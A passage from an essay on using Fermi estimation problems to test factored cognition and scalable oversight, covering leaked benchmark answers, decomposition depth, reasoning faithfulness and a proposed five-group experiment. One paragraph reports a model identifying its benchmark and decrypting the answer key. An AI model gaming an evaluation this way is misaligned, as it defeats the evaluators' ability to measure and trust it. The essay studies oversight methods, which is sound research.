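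The direct estimates therefore need to come from the same model, with the same search tools, number of searches and time. They can also help reveal leaked answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models, points out that a model that had memorised the answers should do relatively well when answering directly, because it would not need to derive them. Unusually accurate direct estimates are a similar warning sign in an experiment on Fermi problems.

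Accurate direct estimates don't prove that a model has memorised the answers, because it may simply know a lot about the subject. Comparing its estimates on public questions and new ones of the same kind would help to distinguish the two. If direct estimates are off by 0.3 orders of magnitude on the public questions and 0.9 on equally difficult new ones, memorisation is the likely explanation. With search agents, the experimenter can also read the logs and exclude any question for which either method found the answer. She has to exclude it from both sets of results so that the methods are compared on the same questions.

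### Banning search and blocking pages

Withholding search from a model is easy, but the model may still remember the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, could answer 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp questions without any tools in at least one of four attempts. Banning search also prevents workers from looking up facts they could legitimately use to answer the leaves. GPT-3.5's average score on REALFP more than doubled when it had the relevant facts, so an experiment without them may mostly measure general knowledge.

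Blocking particular pages lets workers look up leaves, but it misses any copy of the answers that isn't on the list. Dataset authors often include a marker string so that others can find and exclude copies, but Han and colleagues found that some people had removed the string before uploading theirs. Restricting searches to pages from before a test's release depends on pages having correct dates. Encrypting the answers may not be enough either. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

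In a Fermi problem, the page that contains the answer may also be a good source for leaves. Blocking the Bureau of Labor Statistics would hide the number of piano tuners in Chicago, and also employment figures that a worker could reasonably use. *LiveBrowseComp* shows how much a broad block can reduce performance. When the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer, six models answered an average of 6.2 per cent of questions, compared with 26.1 per cent when they had no search at all. The misleading documents that remained seem to have drawn the models away from answers they already knew.

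Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed library instead. The REALFP condition that supplies 20 facts, many of them irrelevant, is a small version of this. But the experimenter has to guess which facts workers will want, which favours the decomposition trees she has thought of.

### Numbers that only the experimenter knows

The experimenter needs to know the answer, but the worker must not be able to look it up. This is hard to arrange because most good reference answers come from public sources. The experimenter can instead measure something herself, or collect estimates before anyone publishes the answer.

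Private measurements, such as the number of marbles in a particular jar, can't be looked up, but they are slow to collect. Outsiders also can't check a private answer key, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič could audit REALFP because it was public. Keeping only the wording of the questions private gives much weaker protection, because a new question about piano tuners is still easy to answer if the worker can find the official count.

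Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set, and every model they tested answered fewer than 2 per cent without tools. Building the set took a lot of work, since the researchers excluded well-known events and answers that might change, paid people to write the questions, and had others check them. They also discarded any question that at least one of three testers could solve within 30 minutes. Such a set has to be replaced as newer models train on later data.

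A recent publication date is less useful for Fermi problems, because many quantities barely change. A model that repeated the official 2021 count of Chicago's instrument repairers and tuners as its answer for 2023 would be off by only 0.01 orders of magnitude. A date after the model's training cutoff also doesn't help if the model can search the web. Collecting estimates before a statistical agency releases a figure for something it has never counted before would be safer, but such figures are rare and the experimenter has to wait for them.

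### Altered questions and artificial products

Rewording a question doesn't reliably remove the advantage of memorisation. In Singh's experiment, exposure still raised scores by 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were paraphrased and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when their structure changed. But the reworded tasks relied on the same hidden link between a label and a value, so they were probably easier to recognise than a thoroughly rewritten Fermi problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of training data that contain reworded test questions.

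Changing the quantities works better, provided the answer changes too. Asking how many dimes would cover Ohio, instead of how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, changes the answer only from about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 3.6 × 10¹⁴, so a memorised answer would still score almost full marks. Asking how many pennies would cover a tennis court lowers the answer to about 700,000. Moving the piano tuner problem to another city is a weaker change, because a model could adjust a memorised answer for Chicago to the new city's population. The experimenter would also need a new reference answer.

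Evans and colleagues made some questions almost impossible to look up by multiplying unrelated quantities. One statement was that the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Nobody publishes that product, but the experimenter can calculate it from a census figure and some geometry. The angle is 142.5 degrees and Moscow has more than 12 million people, so the product is over 1.7 billion and the statement is false.

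However, the wording already provides the decomposition. The worker only has to estimate two numbers and multiply them, so the question tests arithmetic and knowledge of those numbers, not the ability to find sub-questions. With a search engine, it tests very little. The threshold here was also so low that anyone who knew Moscow had more than about 105,000 people could reject the statement.

A more natural combination has the worker do some of the splitting. In the soup can question, the worker estimates how many feet of wrapping it would take to label enough cans to fill an Olympic pool. Probably nobody has published that length outside the question sets, and the worker has to realise that the calculation needs the volume of the pool and the circumference of a can. New questions of this kind are fairly easy to write, and workers can look up the leaves without finding the final answer.

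### When the task is to check an estimate

A defender of Fermi problems could reply that looking up answers is harmless if the experiment tests whether people can check an estimate rather than make one. An expert or a strong model would propose a tree, and bounded workers would judge its steps. It wouldn't matter whether the proposer had looked up the answer, since overseers expect the system they supervise to know things they don't.

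The reply fails if the checkers can also look up the answer and the experimenter scores them only on whether they accept the right final numbers, because they could then ignore the tree. A checker who knew the official number of piano tuners might accept both NASA's tree and Linnemann and Azhar's, even though their estimates of the number of pianos differ tenfold.

Lookup is harmless on both sides only if the experimenter scores checkers on whether they find the faulty step. She can plant errors in some trees and leave others sound. In some faulty trees, she can make two errors cancel so that the final number is right. Checkers could still look up individual leaves, as real overseers would, but a checker who looked up only the final answer would accept the trees with cancelling errors.

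## Problems that are too easy to split

An experimenter can keep the answers private, ban search engines and still learn little from a good result, because Fermi problems may be too easy to split. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A Fermi problem usually splits into an obvious chain of factors.
2. One worker could do the whole problem in the time that factored cognition allows for a single sub-question.
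3. Overseers need many bounded workers to do together what none of them could do alone.
4. Success on Fermi problems is therefore weak evidence that factored cognition will help overseers.

In 2018, Ought partly conceded this in notes on its talk, calling its use of examples such as Fermi estimation "a bit of a sleight of hand". People who split a Fermi problem rely on what they already know about the subject, but for a task far beyond any one person, they would need general methods for learning new concepts and reasoning with them. Ought expected these methods to be harder to get right.

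### How deep the trees are

The programs in REALFP support the first two premises. They typically have two sub-questions. Only 176 of the 928 (19 per cent) have more, and none has more than ten. Kalyan and colleagues contrast Fermi problems with an older question set that typically needs two steps, or three at most, but by this count most REALFP questions need no more steps than that. NASA's piano tuner calculation, with six stated numbers, is longer than most REALFP programs.

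Picking out the relevant facts can also be easy. When Kalyan and colleagues mixed in irrelevant facts chosen at random, their models did as well as with the relevant facts alone. The task got harder only when the irrelevant facts came from similar questions.

Even the longest of these trees is small by the standards of factored cognition. In a 15-minute workspace, one worker could spend a minute and a half on each of ten sub-questions and finish the whole problem. In iterated amplification, the tree grows exponentially with depth. If every worker above the bottom level asks two sub-questions, a tree with ten levels has 1,023 workers.

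The difference in size matters because rare mistakes accumulate. Suppose each worker has a 1 per cent chance of making an uncaught mistake that ruins the final answer. A tree of ten workers then gives a sound answer 90 per cent of the time, but a tree of 1,023 workers does so 0.003 per cent of the time. Large trees therefore need some way to catch mistakes, and an experiment with small trees may never test it. Fermi problems also tolerate mistakes unusually well, because errors in the leaves can offset one another.

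The number of sub-questions is only a rough measure of a problem's difficulty. Dividing the volume of Everest by the volume of a truck takes two sub-questions, but most people would have to split both again. Other sub-questions, such as the number of days in a week, add to the count without making the problem harder.

### What harder tasks add

The film-review experiment shows several difficulties that Fermi problems mostly lack, including context that is hard to divide. The judges saw short quotations instead of the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, but the clues to their age were scattered through the review. Ought found it hard to fit such clues into a short quotation that would correct the impression. In a Fermi problem, the worker at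 a leaf usually needs only a sentence or two of context.

Context can also take a long time to acquire. Ought's 2018 talk gave the example of a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has developed concepts and habits by solving easier problems, and Ought wasn't sure how a group of workers with only 15 minutes each could replace that experience.

People may also disagree about what counts as a right answer. At one acceptance threshold, the film-review procedure rejected 12 true claims, and Ought judged the truth of five of them ambiguous. Such disputes are worse for something like an economic policy, because people can agree on all its consequences and still disagree about whether it was good.

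Errors can also be hard to notice. At the same setting, the procedure accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

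Fermi problems have milder versions of some of these difficulties, such as the unspecified size of "a school" and the tuning frequency missing from NASA's list of assumptions. But few of them require absorbing a long text or learning a new subject.

### Choosing the factors

A defender of Fermi problems can reply that the factors are hard to choose, even if they are easy to multiply. To estimate the number of pizza delivery trucks in Chicago, someone has to think to ask how often people order pizza and how many deliveries a truck can make in a day. A REALFP question contains 3.7 nouns on average, and its facts and sub-questions add about four more. Kalyan and colleagues conclude that the split "is not trivial", because it often depends on things the question doesn't mention.

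The noun count is weak evidence because "days" and "week" can be new nouns too. Bad decompositions are better evidence, such as T5's use of the wrong operation in the punctuation question. Even researchers with plenty of time can choose an unhelpful split, as MacGregor and Armstrong did in the question about Argentine immigrants.

This step also matters for a theoretical reason. Ought pointed out that a system of linked workspaces can carry out any algorithm, so if it can't solve a problem that some algorithm solves, the workers have failed to come up with that algorithm in short steps. Ought proposed treating the choice of method as a separate question. One worker asks how to approach the problem, and others then carry out the approach that comes back. Researchers could try this on Fermi problems, where they can tell whether the approach was good.

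Researchers would need to choose questions that don't have an obvious split. One way to find them is to ask ten people to break each question into a tree of factors, working separately and without filling in any numbers. If nine of them choose the same factors, the question tests little beyond knowledge and arithmetic. If their trees differ widely, the question probably also tests the ability to choose factors.

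This reply weakens the first premise but not the second, because a person who can choose the factors of a short tree can usually fill in the leaves too. A stricter time limit would help, since someone with only three minutes for a ten-leaf problem may do badly alone, much as Bowman and colleagues' participants couldn't read a whole story in five minutes. But the problem would then be too big only because time is short, whereas a real overseer may lack the necessary understanding however much time she has.

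### What success and failure prove

An easy test can still be worth running because failing it would be evidence against the method. Suppose a researcher gives factored cognition a 50 per cent chance of working on the hard tasks that overseers care about. If it does work on them, she thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test on Fermi problems. If it doesn't, she still gives it an 80 per cent chance, because the test is easy. For a difficult textbook exercise attempted by a small group, she puts these two chances at 30 and 2 per cent. The table shows how passing or failing each test should change her initial estimate of 50 per cent.

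| Test | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi problems | 54% | 20% |
| Difficult textbook exercise | 94% | 42% |

Failure on the Fermi problems or success on the textbook exercise changes her mind a lot, while the other two results barely change it. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one test is easy and the other is very hard.

Ought seems to have preferred hard tests. In a discussion under Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020), one commenter thought that Ought had tried things whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than things whose failure would show that factored cognition couldn't work. Harth had asked whether iterated amplification could work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with people. His example of such a demonstration was a group solving a textbook's hardest exercise in limited time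 without having read the book. The commenter agreed that amplification could work in that case, and didn't expect a small group to solve such exercises without additional tricks.

Ought's 2018 plan fits this description. Ought chose "challenge problems" that were particularly likely to strain decomposition, including programming puzzles, textbook problems and checking politicians' claims. One drawback of this strategy was that Ought found its groups' failures on the programming puzzles hard to interpret. But the commenter was giving an impression of Ought's strategy, and Ought didn't follow it consistently, since it suggested trying something simpler after the film reviews.

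Fermi problems could therefore complement Ought's harder tests, provided that the experiment can identify the cause of a failure. If splitting makes already accurate direct estimates worse, that isn't evidence about factored cognition on hard tasks. Small models did worse when a calculator multiplied their factors, but this is also weak evidence, since they may have lacked the knowledge to fill in the leaves. A failure would count more against factored cognition if one person could fill in a tree accurately but isolated workers of similar ability couldn't.

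### Finding faults in a protocol

Simple tasks are also good for finding faults in an experiment's protocol, the rules for what workers see and how they communicate. In the film-review experiment, the expert who argued against a claim could use only quotations from the review. For the claim about the film banned in China, Ought found that the expert could not directly point out the missing link with any quotation. The same rule would look obviously wrong in a trial with Fermi problems, because a critic who could only quote NASA's figures could not object that the tree leaves out how often people tune their pianos.

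Ought proposed letting critics make their own claims as well as quote, but hadn't tested this. It could have tried the change on Fermi problems before asking people to spend weeks on longer texts. Numbers also make some faults easy to trace, such as the misread answers in Fortuna and Bertalanič's debates.

A protocol that works on Fermi problems may still fail on harder tasks, so success proves little about those tasks. Fermi problems are still useful tests because a failure can reveal a flaw in the protocol.

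### Accurate answers and checkable reasoning

Log error measures accuracy against a reference answer, which overseers usually don't have. They have to judge the stated reasoning instead, which helps only if that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it produced the answer.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting questions makes a model's reasoning more faithful. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One example asks whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model answered in several ways:

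- With no written reasoning.
- With a chain of thought, which is ordinary step-by-step reasoning.
- By asking and answering sub-questions in one continuous text.
- By answering each sub-question separately, without seeing the main question, and then combining the answers.

In one test of faithfulness, the user suggested a wrong answer. If a model adopts the suggestion without mentioning it, the stated reasoning doesn't fully explain the answer. In another test, the researchers had the model put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, continue from there and answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its written reasoning.

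| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 79.7% | 63.1% | – |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 64.7% | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 72.6% | 33.6% |

Answering the sub-questions separately was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a chain of thought. But after a wrong suggestion from the user, it was the most accurate method, 7.9 points ahead of the chain of thought, because a model given only a question about the size of a kangaroo's pouch isn't shown what the user thinks about Scooby-Doo. Splitting the question within one text didn't give this protection, and its accuracy fell the most of the three methods with written reasoning.

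The planted-mistake test is harder to interpret. A model that notices the mistake and still gives the right answer counts as less faithful, although an overseer might be pleased that it noticed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested only one model, from 2023, so their figures may not apply to current models. They didn't know whether the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness would persist after further training.

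In a Fermi problem, a program can combine the sub-answers, so nobody can ignore them at the last step. The overseer then knows exactly how the answer depends on each factor, but not whether the factors are right or where they came from. A person who designs a tree and fills it in alone could choose the factors to reach a number she already had in mind, which is harder when strangers supply the values.

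Split estimates could therefore be more useful to an overseer than direct ones even if their log errors are larger. An experiment to test this has to measure both how accurate the estimates are and how well people can check them.

### An experiment with five groups

Such an experiment needs questions that are harder to split than most of those in REALFP. The experimenter could discard questions with an obvious split and run a pilot in which some people get 30 minutes for the whole question and others get three. She would keep the questions for which three minutes is clearly too little. The answers have to be impossible to look up. If results vary as much as they did in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, she would need about 220 questions to detect a gain of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM).

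Every estimate gets 30 minutes of working time in total, either from one person or from ten people with three minutes each. With language models, every method gets the same amount of computation, and writing the sub-questions counts toward that amount.

| Group | What a worker sees | Who makes the split |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The main question | Nobody |
| Whole tree | The main question and every sub-question | The experimenter |
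| Isolated, supplied tree | One sub-question | The experimenter |
| Isolated, own tree | One question and the answers to its sub-questions | The workers |
| Checkers | A finished estimate, which may contain a planted error | The experimenter |

Comparing the direct group with the whole-tree group shows whether a good tree improves estimates when one person does all the work. The two groups with supplied trees differ in whether workers can see the rest of the problem, and the two isolated groups differ in who makes the split. In the group that makes its own tree, the first worker writes sub-questions for strangers, who can answer them or split them again. This can cause problems that a supplied tree avoids. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context, then repeated them instead of rewording them.

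With human participants, the isolated groups have an unfair advantage, because ten people know more than one and their errors may partly cancel. The experimenter can correct for this by building extra estimates from the whole-tree group, taking each leaf from a different person. If these combined estimates are more accurate than those of the isolated groups, the number of people can't explain the difference. Each person in the whole-tree group could still decide how long to spend on each leaf, which is one of the things isolated workers can't do.

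#### Testing the checkers

The checkers would receive trees with six factors. In half of them, the experimenter would have multiplied or divided one factor by ten, sometimes adding a second error to cancel the first. The checkers would have to name a wrong factor or say that none was wrong. A comparison group would see the same estimates written as paragraphs of argument, without a list of factors.

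Even a tenfold error is hard to find among rough guesses. Suppose the original factors and the checker's own guesses are all typically off by a factor of 2, with independent, log-normal errors. A checker who objects to any factor more than five times higher or lower than her own guess will object to the planted error 76 per cent of the time, but she will also object to something in 47 per cent of the sound trees. If she objects only to differences of more than tenfold, she raises false alarms in just 11 per cent of the sound trees but catches only half of the planted errors. The experimenter therefore has to report false alarms as well as successes, and should probably let checkers look up individual factors.

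Omitted factors and wrong operations deserve a separate test, because a checker who examines factors one at a time could easily miss them.

#### Reading the results

The table gives four possible sets of results, with invented average errors in OOM.

| Direct | Whole tree | Isolated, supplied tree | Isolated, own tree | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Isolated workers can find and use good splits |
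| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | They can use a good split but can't find one |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Isolation causes the harm |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | These questions don't benefit from splitting |

The results in the first row would support factored cognition and answer much of the objection. If people in the pilot who had three minutes for the whole question were off by 1.5 OOM, the isolated group would have done something none of its members could do alone in the same time. It would also have nearly matched one person with 30 minutes and a good tree. That would partly answer a question Ought asked in 2018, whether a group of bounded workers can match a single person working for longer.

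The second row would count more against amplification than against debate, because amplification's workers have to find the splits themselves, while in debate the debaters propose them and the judge only has to check the steps. The third row would count against any method that isolates its workers in this way, and the failure would be hard to dismiss because the task was easy and the tree was good. The fourth row would be weak evidence for or against factored cognition on harder tasks, although it would suggest that isolation does little damage.

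The checkers' results could change the conclusion for any of these rows. If checkers find planted errors no more often in trees than in paragraphs, the accuracy in the first row would help with forecasting but do little for oversight. If they find most of the errors in trees and few in paragraphs, an overseer might reasonably choose split estimates even in the fourth row, where splitting slightly reduces accuracy.
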